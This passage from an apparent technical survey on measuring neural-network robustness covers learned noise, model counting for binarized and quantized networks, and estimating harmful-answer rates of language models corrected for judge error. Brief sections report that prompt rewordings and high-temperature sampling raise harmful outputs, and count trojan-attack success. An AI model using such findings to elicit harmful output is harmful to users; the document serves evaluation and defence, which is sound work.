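More precise weights need more variables. A flip probability of 0.5%, or 1/200, takes eight extra variables per pixel, or 800 for a 100-pixel image. Dudek and colleagues gave their tool up to eight hours on each of 930 formulas from Baluta and colleagues. It solved 622 when every weight was 2/3 and 394 when the weights were random multiples of 0.1. They say it works well only up to about 100 input variables and about three decimal places. Noise that affects neighboring pixels together, such as blur, would also need extra variables to describe how the pixels are related, because each pixel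 has a separate weight.

### When the distribution is unknown

Testers often don't know what noise a system will meet. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore look for the most damaging distribution in an allowed set $\mathcal{D}$. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the resulting share is

$$S_{\max}(x) = \sup_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \; \Pr_{x' \sim D}\big[\arg\max_k \, p(k \mid x') \neq y\big].$$

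They approximate it by training a noise generator against a fixed classifier. A small network produces the settings of a Gaussian mixture, a blend of several bell-shaped distributions. The generator draws low-resolution noise from the mixture, enlarges it to image size and squeezes it so that no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the generator to reduce the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class. Wang and colleagues then draw noise from the trained generator and count how often it changes the classifier's answer on test images that were originally classified correctly.

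For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 16/255$, the average adversarial share was 2.8% under uniform noise, 4.7% under Gaussian noise and 23.7% under the learned noise. AutoAttack succeeded on all the images.

The result depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{D}$. Wang and colleagues prove that if $\mathcal{D}$ includes every distribution within the size limit, the result is the same as under a worst-case attack, because a distribution can put all its probability on a single adversarial input. The learned figure falls between the usual ones and the worst case only because the generator can adapt to the classifier but has limited freedom.

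The learned figure may also be lower than the highest share possible within the allowed set, because training may miss the most damaging distribution. In the experiments, noise that didn't depend on the image reached a share of 26.8%, while noise that could depend on it reached only 15.8%. A generator that takes the image as input can still produce noise that doesn't depend on it, so its true maximum must be at least 26.8%. A tester can use the learned figure as a warning that uniform noise is too mild, but not to rule out worse plausible noise.

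### Prompts and decoding

For a language model, the region is a set of prompts, which may contain one prompt or many rewordings of it. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The worst of 25 rewordings had a 19% chance. If users chose among these 26 wordings equally often, the average chance of a harmful answer would be at least 0.19/26, or 0.7%, which is thousands of times the chance for the original wording.

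The decoding rule can matter as much. Suppose a model has three possible one-token answers: a refusal with probability 0.90, a harmless remark with probability 0.06 and a harmful answer with probability 0.04.

| Decoding rule | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% |
| Sampling at temperature 1, top-p of 0.95 | 0% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 4% |
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 14% |

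A top-p of 0.97 would keep the harmful answer, because the other two add up to only 0.96.

Testers also need to say which prompts they include. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) looked only at prompts that models answered harmlessly, without refusing, under greedy decoding. When the models sampled at temperature 2, a judge labeled between 0.72% and 1.40% of their answers to these prompts as harmful. Readers can infer little from that range about prompts that the models refuse under greedy decoding, which are more likely to be requests for harmful material.

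### Inputs that the network already gets wrong

Testers usually leave out inputs that the network misclassifies from the start, which can make an inaccurate network look reliable. One of the networks that Wang and colleagues tested classified only 57.0% of the photographs in the Tiny ImageNet collection correctly. Uniform noise changed 4.8% of its predictions on the photographs it had classified correctly. Counting the other 43.0% as failures too raises the failure rate to 45.8%.

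Noise sometimes corrects a network's mistake, so a tester who includes misclassified images must also choose what to compare each prediction with. The correction counts as a success if the comparison is with the true label, but as a failure if it is with the network's original prediction.

### Errors by the judge

A computer can grade an image classifier by checking whether two labels match, but grading a language model requires an automatic judge to read the answer, and when harmful responses are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful response but wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 1,000. In a million responses, the judge flags all 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. About ten of every eleven flags are false, so the measured rate is about eleven times the true one.

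Missed responses distort the estimate less than false positives do. A judge that misses a fifth of harmful responses lowers the count of true flags from 100 to 80, so the total falls only from 1,100 to 1,080. For this reason, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, chose their prompts mainly to reduce false positives when using a language model to label posts that break Pinterest's rules.

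A standard correction uses the judge's two error rates. Let $M$ be the true probability of a harmful response and $\tilde{M}$ the share of responses the judge flags. Let $t$ be the share of harmful responses it flags (its sensitivity) and $f$ the share of harmless responses it flags (its false-positive rate). The flags consist of true and false ones, so

$$\tilde{M} = tM + f(1 - M) = f + (t - f)M.$$

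Solving for $M$ gives

$$M = \frac{\tilde{M} - f}{t - f}.$$

In the example, $\tilde{M}$ is 0.0010999, $f$ is 0.001 and $t$ is 1, so the formula gives 0.0001. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to allow for errors in medical tests (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. The correction still works if harmful responses are more common in the validation data than in the test data, provided that $t$ and $f$ are the same in both.

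The difficulty is that testers have to estimate $t$ and $f$ from responses that people have labeled. If $n$ is the number of responses in the test, and the validation data contain $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{\tilde{M}(1-\tilde{M})}{n} + \frac{M^2\,t(1-t)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-M)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right].$$

For rare harm, the last term is usually what limits precision. With 10,000 harmless validation responses and $f = 0.001$, it alone gives a standard error of about 0.0003, three times the true probability in the example. Reducing that to half the true probability would take about 400,000 hand-labeled responses. It takes far less labeling to have people check the roughly 1,100 flagged responses in the million, count the harmful ones and divide that count by $t$. A small percentage error in $t$ then changes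 the result by only about the same percentage.

A survey of Covid-19 infections in Santa Clara County, California, had the same difficulty. About 1.5% of tests were positive, and the false-positive rate in calibration was 0.5%. Subtracting the second figure from the first suggests that about 1% of people had been infected, but *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that a prevalence of zero was also plausible, given the uncertainty in the false-positive rate.

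The correction can fail in other ways:

- If $t = f$, the judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. The denominator is zero, and the flags carry no information. If $t$ is only slightly larger than $f$, small errors in either produce large errors in the result.
- If the judge flags a smaller share than $f$, the estimate is negative. In one batch of conversations described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No correction can recover a rate from zero flags.
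- If the error rates differ between models, a correction measured on one can mislead on another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on exam questions. Using the same error rates for both could rank the less accurate model first.

As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

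### A specification to fill in

A figure is reproducible if the tester reports the following along with it.

| Choice | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Any label except …, or only the label … | Answers that judge … scores at … or above |
| Region | Images within … of each test image | The prompt …, or rewordings produced by … |
| Distribution | Uniform, or noise of type … and strength … | Probability of each prompt: … |
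| Decoding rule | Argmax | Greedy, or sampling at temperature … and top-p …, up to … tokens |
| Inputs that fail from the start | Left out (… of …), or counted as failures | Prompts with a harmful greedy answer: left out, or included |
| Labeling errors | Share of test labels that are wrong: … | Sensitivity … and false-positive rate …, from … hand-labeled answers |

The choice of method then depends on the size of the region, the rarity of the event and the type of network. The tester can go down this list and stop at the first case that fits:

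1. If the region is small enough, run the network on every input in it. The region with at most two flips has only 5,051 images, so nothing more elaborate is necessary.
2. If the event is common enough, draw inputs or answers at random and count the failures. A standard error of 10% of a probability $S$ takes about $100/S$ samples, which is 100,000 for an event with probability 1 in 1,000 and 100 billion for 1 in a billion. This works for any network.
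3. If the network is binarized and has up to about 100 input bits, use model counting, with weights if the inputs are not equally likely.
4. If the network is small, has real-valued inputs and takes only a few of them, split the region into pieces and prove which pieces are safe.
5. For larger networks, including language models, use rare-event methods such as importance sampling.

A tester who needs a guaranteed error bound rather than a statistical estimate should try the third and fourth options before sampling.

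## Counting adversarial inputs of a binarized network

A binarized network's weights and neurons take only two values, so a tester can write the network as a logical formula. The tester then adds the conditions that the input is within $k$ pixel flips of an original image and that the network gives it a different label. Each adversarial input within $k$ flips is then an assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula. Model counting finds the number of these assignments, and dividing it by the number of all inputs within $k$ flips gives the adversarial share under a uniform distribution.

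### From neurons to thresholds

A neuron in a binarized network receives $n$ inputs, each +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by a weight, also +1 or −1, and adds up the products. It then adds a constant, rescales the total, and outputs +1 if the result is at least zero and −1 otherwise.

Each product is +1 if the input agrees with the weight and −1 otherwise. If $a$ of the $n$ inputs agree, the products add up to $a - (n - a) = 2a - n$, so the neuron's output depends only on $a$. Usually the output is +1 when $a$ reaches some threshold. If the rescaling multiplies by a negative number, the output is +1 when $a$ is small enough.

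Baluta and colleagues give an example with three inputs, three weights of +1 and a constant of −2. The rescaling adds 0.37, multiplies by 0.8 and adds 2, so the neuron outputs +1 when

$$0.8\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2 + 0.37) + 2 \ge 0,$$

which simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge -0.87$. The sum equals $2a - 3$, so the condition is $a \ge 1.065$. Because $a$ is a whole number, this is the same as $a \ge 2$, and the decimals disappear without any approximation. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, used this rounding in 2017 to produce the first exact translation of a deep neural network into logic.

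In logical notation, +1 becomes 1 (true), −1 becomes 0 (false), and $\bar{x}$ is the opposite of $x$. The neuron above becomes $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge 2$. If the weight on $x_2$ were −1, the sum would contain $\bar{x}_2$ instead of $x_2$.

The output layer picks the class with the highest score, so encoding it takes one more step. For every pair of classes $i$ and $j$, the formula has a variable that is true when the score of class $i$ is at least that of class $j$. The network outputs class $i$ when all of that class's comparisons are true. Neurons with the same weight for both classes cancel out, so each comparison is also a threshold.

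### A network with three inputs

Baluta and colleagues also describe a complete network with three inputs, five hidden neurons and one output:

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_1 &= 1 \;\text{ when }\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge 2\\
v_2 &= 1 \;\text{ when }\; x_1 + \bar{x}_2 + x_3 \ge 1\\
v_3 &= 1 \;\text{ when }\; \bar{x}_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge 1\\
v_4 &= 1 \;\text{ when }\; x_1 + x_2 + \bar{x}_3 \ge 1\\
v_5 &= 1 \;\text{ when }\; \bar{x}_1 + \bar{x}_2 + x_3 \ge 1\\
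y &= 1 \;\text{ when }\; v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + v_4 + v_5 \ge 5
\end{aligned}
$$

The output is 1 only if all five hidden neurons are 1, which happens for the inputs 011, 101 and 111.

| Input | Flips from 111 | Hidden neurons equal to 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | none | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | $v_5$ | 0 |
| 001 | 2 | $v_1$, $v_4$ | 0 |
| 010 | 2 | $v_1$, $v_2$ | 0 |
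| 100 | 2 | $v_1$, $v_3$ | 0 |
| 000 | 3 | $v_1$ | 0 |

Suppose the original input is 111, which the network labels 1. An input is adversarial within $k$ flips if

$$\bar{x}_1 + \bar{x}_2 + \bar{x}_3 \le k \quad\text{and}\quad y = 0.$$

The condition on flips is another threshold, so the same method handles it. Within one flip, one of the four inputs, 110, is adversarial (25%). Within two flips, four of the seven inputs are adversarial (57%).

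The count depends only on the network's outputs, so changing the weights affects it only if an output changes. Fixing $v_2$, $v_3$ and $v_4$ at 1 never changes the output, because each of them is 0 only when $v_1$ is also 0. But removing $x_2$ from $v_1$, so that the neuron tests $x_1 + x_3 \ge 2$, changes the output for 011 to 0, which raises the number of adversarial inputs within one flip of 111 from one to two.

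### From thresholds to clauses

Most model counters accept formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which are lists of clauses that must all be true. Each clause is a list of variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true. The condition for $v_2$ is already a clause: $x_1$ or $\bar{x}_2$ or $x_3$. The condition for $v_1$ takes three clauses, one for each pair of inputs, because at least two of three inputs are 1 exactly when every pair contains a 1.

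Larger thresholds require too many clauses to write this way. "At least 50 of 100" would need one for every set of 51 inputs, or about $10^{29}$. Encoders avoid this by adding helper variables. NPAQ, a tool by Baluta and colleagues, encodes a circuit that sorts the inputs with the 1s first. At least $k$ inputs are 1 exactly when the $k$-th sorted value is 1. The total number of clauses then grows in proportion to the size of the network.

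### Why helper variables can spoil the count

Verification tools usually only have to decide whether any adversarial input exists. An encoding is good enough for this if it preserves satisfiability, meaning that the new formula has a solution exactly when the old one does, even if the two have different numbers of solutions.

Baluta and colleagues show this for the condition $x_1 + x_3 \ge 2$, whose only solution is $x_1 = x_3 = 1$. Their sorting circuit adds two helpers, $s_1$ for the larger value and $s_2$ for the smaller, and produces the formula

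$$(x_1 \lor \bar{s}_2) \land (x_3 \lor \bar{s}_2) \land (x_1 \lor x_3 \lor \bar{s}_1) \land s_2,$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". The last clause makes $s_2$ true, which forces both inputs to be 1. But no clause then fixes $s_1$, so the formula has two solutions instead of one.

Dividing by two would not correct the count in general, because the number of extra solutions can vary from input to input. For example, the formula $(x_1 \lor \bar{h}) \land (x_2 \lor h)$ uses a helper variable $h$ to express "$x_1$ or $x_2$". The inputs 01 and 10 each allow only one value of $h$, but 11 allows both, so the formula has four solutions for three inputs.

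An encoding can also lose solutions. To decide whether "$x_1$ or $x_2$" has a solution, a solver may set $x_1$ to 1. This gives the right answer but drops the solution $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$.

Baluta and colleagues therefore require a stronger property, which they call equi-witnessability in the preprint and equicardinality in the published version. It has two conditions:

- Every solution of the original formula extends to at least one solution of the new formula.
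- Every solution of the new formula, with the helpers ignored, is a solution of the original.

The counter then performs projected counting, which counts solutions that differ only in the helper variables as one. In the example with $h$, this reduces the count from four to three. For a network, the counter projects onto the input pixels. The variables for hidden neurons add no solutions because the input determines their values.

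Baluta and colleagues prove that joining encodings with "and" preserves equi-witnessability, as long as the encodings share only original variables. An encoder can therefore translate a network one neuron at a time and add the conditions on flips and labels, and the combined formula still gives the right count.

### Exact counting and decision diagrams

An exact counter picks a variable, counts the solutions where it is true and those where it is false, and adds the two counts. Without shortcuts, this would mean trying every input, so counters use two. If the remaining clauses split into groups with no variables in common, the counter handles each group separately and multiplies their counts. If it reaches a group of clauses it has already counted, it reuses the stored answer.

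Another approach, called compilation, turns the formula into a structure that makes counting easy. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one variable at a time, in a fixed order, and merges branches that lead to the same result. The three-input network outputs 1 when $x_3$ is 1 and at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, so its diagram needs only three tests:

1. If $x_3$ is 0, output 0. Otherwise go to test 2.
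2. If $x_1$ is 1, output 1. Otherwise go to test 3.
3. Output $x_2$.

Counting works backwards from the last test. Half of the inputs that reach test 3 produce a 1. At test 2, the share that produce a 1 is the average of 1 and 1/2, which is 3/4. At test 1, it is the average of 0 and 3/4, which is 3/8, so three of the eight inputs produce a 1. If a pixel is more likely to be white than black, a weighted average replaces the plain one.

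The same pass can count adversarial inputs separately for each number of flips, so a single diagram gives their share for every $k$. Around the input 111, there is one adversarial input at one flip, three at two flips and one at three flips.

The difficulty is the size of the diagram. For a single neuron with $n$ inputs, the diagram only has to track how many inputs have agreed with the weights so far, and about $n^2$ nodes are enough. A layer of 100 neurons has 100 of these counts, and in the worst case the diagram needs a separate node for every combination of them.

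### Why no method is fast on every network

Baluta and colleagues prove that counting the inputs of a binarized network with a given property is #P-hard. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions, where a computer can check each proposed solution quickly. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P.

The proof turns any CNF formula into a binarized network and a property with the same number of solutions. A fast method for counting solutions for networks would therefore also quickly count the solutions of any CNF formula. In the three-input network, for example, neurons $v_2$ to $v_5$ each compute a clause, and the output neuron joins them with "and".

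Even a rough count is hard to compute in the worst case. An estimate that is always within a factor of two of the true count is zero only when the formula has no solutions. Computing it would therefore determine whether the formula has any, and no known algorithm does that quickly for every formula.

Programs called SAT solvers can decide whether many formulas with millions of clauses can be satisfied in reasonable time, which makes it practical to reduce counting to a series of yes-or-no questions. The computer scientist Larry Stockmeyer showed that this works in principle for approximate counts, and usable tools followed in the 2000s.

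### Approximate counting with random parity constraints

ApproxMC, the counter inside NPAQ, estimates a large number of solutions by adding random parity constraints until few enough solutions remain to list. For each constraint, it picks each input variable with probability 1/2 and tosses a coin to decide whether the number of 1s among the chosen variables must be odd or even. Any given solution satisfies each constraint with probability 1/2.

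After $m$ such constraints, about $1/2^m$ of the solutions remain. The counter uses a SAT solver to list them, and if it finds $r$, it estimates the total as $r \cdot 2^m$. For example, if a formula has a million solutions, 14 constraints leave about 61. If the solver finds 58, the estimate is 58 × 16,384, or about 950,000.

The estimate is reliable because whether one solution satisfies the random constraints is independent of whether another does. The standard deviation of the number of solutions that satisfy them is therefore at most the square root of the mean, so it is below 8 when the mean is 61. The counter repeats the procedure with new random constraints and takes the median, which makes a badly wrong answer less likely.

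If the true count is $N$ and the estimate is $c$, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\left[\frac{N}{1+\varepsilon} \le c \le (1+\varepsilon)N\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The user chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and the failure probability $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more surviving solutions in each round, and a smaller $\delta$ requires more rounds.

The guarantee bounds the relative error, however rare the solutions are. When solutions are ten times rarer, random sampling needs about ten times as many samples, while the parity method needs three or four fewer constraints because it has fewer solutions to cut away. Baluta and colleagues found in tests that the number of solutions had little effect on the running time.

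### The 2019 counts

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after shrinking each image to 10 × 10 pixels and making every pixel black or white. They trained four networks and chose 30 test images at random. For each network and image, they counted the adversarial inputs at most two pixel flips away, and those exactly three, four and five flips away. They limited each count to 24 hours.

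| Neurons in each hidden layer | Top-1 accuracy | Up to 2 flips | Exactly 3 | Exactly 4 | Exactly 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% (26 images) |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% (29 images) | 21.2% (26 images) | 38.7% (13 images) |

The percentages are average adversarial shares. Where counting did not finish for every image, the number in parentheses is how many images it finished for. The networks are much less accurate than the one Goodfellow and colleagues tested on full-size digits.

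Baluta and colleagues conclude that the least accurate of the four networks has the fewest adversarial inputs and the most accurate has the most. Both statements are true only for five flips. At two, three and four flips, the network with 80% accuracy has the smallest share of adversarial inputs and the one with 79% has the largest.

The result for five flips is also the weakest, because 17 of the 30 counts for the most accurate network timed out. The average over all 30 would be 16.8%, lower than for any other network, if none of the images around those 17 originals were adversarial, and 73.4% if all of them were. The jump from 21.2% at four flips to 38.7% at five may partly reflect the change from 26 images to 13.

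### How accurate the counts were

Baluta and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, so each count has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. Within that factor, the true share behind a counted share of 38.7% could be anywhere from 21.5% to 69.7%. At two flips, the largest and smallest averages in the table differ by a factor of only 1.5, so the guarantee alone is not enough to establish the ranking.

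The actual errors were probably much smaller. In another part of the study, Baluta and colleagues trained networks to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They changed only a person's marital status, gender or race and counted separately how often the prediction stayed the same, rose or fell. It stayed the same for 72.5% to 89.2% of possible records, depending on the network and the feature.

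The three shares should add up to 100%. For the 12 combinations of network and feature, the totals range from 98.4% to 103.1%, which would be very unlikely if individual counts were often wrong by tens of percent. Baluta and colleagues also repeated three of the counts with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The results changed by less than 10%, but the running time rose from at most about 20 minutes to between 3 and 9 hours.

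For the digits, simpler methods would have given better answers. There are about 75 million ways to flip exactly five of 100 pixels, and the largest network has about 51,000 weights. A program that processes 64 binary weights at a time could test every image in about 60 billion steps, which would take minutes on one processor core. Random sampling would also have worked well for shares this large, because 10,000 images are enough to estimate a share to within about one percentage point.

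Counting is more useful for large regions, which have too many inputs to try one by one. The census records, for example, have 66 binary features, so there are $2^{66}$ possible records. NPAQ finished 97.1% of its 1,056 counts within the time limit, and the largest formulas had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses.

### Counts after adversarial training

Earlier work had suggested that ordinary binarized networks might be more robust than adversarially trained ones. Baluta and colleagues tested this with two methods of adversarial training. One prepares the attacked images before retraining starts, while the other creates new ones during retraining and uses them for half of each batch. They saved each network after one epoch (a pass through the data) and again after five, which gave 16 retrained networks.

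The table shows the average number of adversarial inputs within two flips, out of 5,051 images in each region.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Ordinary training | Attacks prepared beforehand (1 epoch, 5 epochs) | Attacks created during retraining (1 epoch, 5 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 561 | 942, 776 | 615, 960 |
| 50, 20 | 789 | 1,063, 1,249 | 664, 932 |
| 100, 50 | 518 | 639, 431 | 961, 804 |
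| 200, 100, 100 | 664 | 607, 890 | 549, 619 |

Eleven of the 16 retrained networks had more adversarial inputs than the original. Each count may be off by a factor of 1.8, so the ratio of two counts may be off by a factor of 3.2. None of the increases is that large, so counting error could explain all of them. If the errors were closer to 10%, most of the increases would be real, since nine of the eleven exceed 20%. Running each network on all 5,051 images would have given exact counts.

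Even exact counts would not show that adversarial training caused the increases. The retrained networks had also received more training, and the single-hidden-layer network's accuracy rose from 76% to between 82% and 84%. Each figure comes from a single network and 30 images. Three of the four retrained versions of the largest network had fewer adversarial inputs than the original, so the effect may depend on network size.

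### Test images compared with all possible images

Baluta and colleagues also counted how often trojan attacks succeed, for each of the four networks and five chosen labels. There are $2^{96}$ possible images that contain the attacker's pattern.

The attack's success rate on test images poorly predicted its success rate on all possible images with the pattern. One network gave the chosen label to 77.7% of test images with the pattern but to only 0.19% of all possible images with it. For another chosen label, the figures were 74.2% and 70.3%. Baluta and colleagues saved each network at three stages of the attack. The stage with the highest success rate on test images also had the highest count over all possible images in only half of the 20 cases.

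The two figures cover different inputs, so neither corrects the other. Nearly all of the $2^{96}$ images look like random noise, which a digit reader would almost never receive. The figure for the test images is the relevant one for an attacker who adds the pattern to real digits.

Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2021), in *QuantifyML*, found a similar contrast where every input is meaningful. They trained small networks to recognize properties of graphs with four nodes. Each input is a 4 × 4 grid of zeros and ones that shows which nodes have arrows to which, so there are 65,536 possible inputs. One property was being a preorder, which means that every node has an arrow to itself and that if arrows lead from A to B and from B to C, one also leads from A to C.

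The network for this property was 95.8% accurate on test data and 88.3% accurate on all graphs. Its precision, the share of its positive answers that were correct, fell from 93.0% to 4.3%. Only 355 of the 65,536 graphs are preorders, so false positives on the other graphs greatly outnumbered the correct positive answers.

### Counting through program analysis

QuantifyML, the tool in that study, writes the trained network as a C program, so it does not need a special encoding for each kind of network. CBMC then translates the program into clauses, and a projected model counter counts the inputs for which the program returns a given answer. The same process works for decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of simple tests to it.

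This generality produces large formulas. The counters timed out on neural networks for graphs with more than four nodes, and QuantifyML could not handle any neural network for images. Usman and colleagues got results for a small network that gives aircraft steering advice to avoid collisions. The network obeyed one safety rule on all 228 test inputs the rule covered, but counting showed that it broke the rule on about 26% of all inputs the rule covers.

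The counts for this network are around $10^{94}$, which suggests that the tool counted every possible 64-bit value of each input. If these values are floating-point numbers, they are much closer together near zero, so 26% of them do not necessarily fill 26% of the region. Measuring the share of a region's volume requires different methods.

In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues study networks between these extremes. A quantized network rounds every number to a limited precision, here 8 bits, so its inputs are countable but its neurons can take many values. Each hidden neuron outputs zero if its total is negative, the largest allowed value if the total is too high, and the rounded total otherwise.

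The tool VerQ2 follows these three cases through the network neuron by neuron, a technique called symbolic execution. At each step, a solver checks whether any input in the region fits all the cases chosen so far, and VerQ2 drops the branch if none does. It then counts the adversarial inputs at the end of each remaining branch. A network with $n$ neurons could have $3^n$ branches, but VerQ2 drops most of them early when the region is small.

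Downing and colleagues compared two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a person's voice. In one region, where two measurements vary over 33 values each, network A misclassified 12 of the 1,089 inputs and network B misclassified 273. Over 11 regions, however, the average share of adversarial inputs was 9.6% for A and 4.6% for B, so a tester who looked at only one region could easily choose the wrong network.

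Counting is most useful when adversarial inputs are very rare. In a region with about 2.95 billion inputs, VerQ2 found exactly 374 that the network misclassified, or about 1 in 8 million. Random sampling would need about 800 million samples to estimate that share with a relative standard error of 10%.

VerQ2 lists adversarial inputs one at a time, so it works best when there are few or none. In 160 tests with 11 varying measurements, it gave an exact count in 119, and in 114 of these the count was zero. In the other 41, it could give only a minimum. The exact counts took about a minute on average, compared with an estimated 22 hours or more to try every input. The networks had at most 70 hidden neurons.

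### Counts with checkable proofs

The reliability of a count depends on the software that produced it. Usman and colleagues counted how often a decision tree still gave the right label when every pixel of a digit could change slightly. For one image of a 4, the count gave 99.99%, but the tree was right on only 63.6% of 10,000 random samples from the same region. That difference is too large to be due to chance. The cause could be an approximate count or a mistake in the translation or the sampling, and these two figures are not enough to tell which.

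Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a counter for binarized networks that produces a certificate with each result. The certificate records the number of parity constraints and the solutions that remained after adding them. A separate program checks those solutions, then has a solver produce a proof that no others remained and checks that proof. The proof is a chain of small deductions that ends in a contradiction. Yang and colleagues proved mathematically that the checking software is correct.

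Earlier certificates were impractical for neural networks because of the helper variables. A certificate has to give the value of every variable in every solution it lists, and a network with a few hundred neurons can produce millions of helper variables. Yang and colleagues removed them by modifying the solver to work with neurons directly.

For each neuron, the solver tracks how many inputs agree with the weights and how many are still undecided. For example, suppose a neuron's output $x_4$ is 1 exactly when $x_1 + \bar{x}_2 + x_3 \ge 2$. If the solver has set $x_4$ to 0 and $x_3$ to 1, neither of the other terms can be 1, so it immediately sets $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$.

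Yang and colleagues tested the counter on the 960 robustness queries from the 2019 study and allowed up to 5,000 seconds for each count. They used the same settings, $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, for the approximate counters.

| Counter | How it represents neurons | Queries counted | Queries with a checked certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganak (exact) | Clauses | 424 | Makes no certificates |
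| ApproxMC | Clauses | 770 | Makes no certificates |
| ApproxMC with certificates | Clauses | 663 | 41 (4%) |
| New counter | Directly | 868 | Makes no certificates |
| New counter with certificates | Directly | 832 | 827 (86%) |

On queries that both certified methods completed, the new method was 218 times as fast on average. This average covers at most the 41 queries that the older method could certify, so it may not apply to harder ones. Without certificates, the improvement was smaller, from 770 completed queries to 868.

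Deciding whether an adversarial input exists was far easier than counting adversarial inputs. The new solver did this for all 960 queries in at most 75 seconds each. The region contained no adversarial input in 125 queries (13%), and the checker confirmed the proof for 124 of these. The average shares from 2019 therefore combine some regions that have no adversarial inputs with others where they are common.

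Yang and colleagues also found a bug in the new solver when they ran its proofs through the checker, and they say ordinary testing would have had trouble finding it. In some cases, the solver recorded an input as agreeing with a weight when the two differed, which led to false conclusions about neurons.

A valid certificate shows that the counter followed its procedure for the random constraints it drew. The count can still be off by a factor of up to 1.8, and there is up to a 20% chance that it is off by more. The checker starts from the formula, so it would not detect a mistake in translating the trained network into that formula. Such mistakes are easier to spot when the formula has one constraint per neuron than when it has millions of clauses.

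Yang and colleagues took their queries from the 2019 study, so the largest network whose adversarial inputs they counted has 100 input pixels and 400 hidden neurons. They suggest that the method could lead to certified results for binarized image and language models, which are far larger.

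## Measuring the unsafe share of a real-valued network's input region

Most networks take real numbers as inputs, so even a tiny region around an input contains infinitely many points. Testers therefore measure the share of the region's volume that gives unsafe outputs instead of counting points. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the "number" of unsafe points to mean the portion of the input space that they fill. This portion is the adversarial share under a uniform distribution, with the unsafe outputs as the adversarial set. For any other distribution, testers add up probability instead of volume.

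### What "exact" means for real inputs

Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

where ReLU, the most common neuron function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose outputs above 0.5 are unsafe. The output is above 0.5 when $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$, which describes a triangle in one corner of the square. Its two short sides have length 0.5, so its area is 0.125 and the unsafe share is 12.5%.

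In a large network, the unsafe region has far too many pieces to work out by hand. One option is to round the inputs to a grid and count the unsafe grid points, which gives a share that is exact only for that grid. With one decimal place, the square has 11 × 11 = 121 points, of which 15 are unsafe (12.4%). Six more lie exactly on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$, and counting them as unsafe would raise the share to 17.4%. With two decimal places, the share is 12.5% without the points on the line and 13.0% with them.

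The other option is to keep the inputs continuous and compute lower and upper bounds on the share, which tighten as the computation continues.

### The exact-count algorithm

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, gave the first counting algorithm for general networks that does not convert them into logical formulas. It uses a verifier, a program that decides whether a box contains any input with a given property. A box is a set of inputs defined by a range for each input value. Starting with the whole region as one box, the algorithm works as follows:

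1. Ask the verifier whether the box contains an unsafe point. If it does not, the whole box is safe and adds nothing to the total.
2. If it does, ask whether the box also contains a safe point. If it does not, the whole box is unsafe, so add its size to the total.
3. If the box contains both, cut it in half and start again at step 1 with each half.

When no boxes remain, the total divided by the size of the region is the unsafe share.

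On a grid, the algorithm always finishes, because repeated cuts eventually leave a single point in each box. With continuous inputs, it may never finish. In the unit square, for example, some box always crosses the slanted line, however small the boxes are. Marzari and colleagues say a verifier for continuous inputs would make the grid unnecessary, but even with one, the algorithm would keep splitting boxes along a slanted boundary forever.

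They also prove that the counting problem, like the one for binarized networks, is #P-hard. Each box can require two calls to the verifier, and each call must solve an NP-complete problem, for which no known method is fast in every case.

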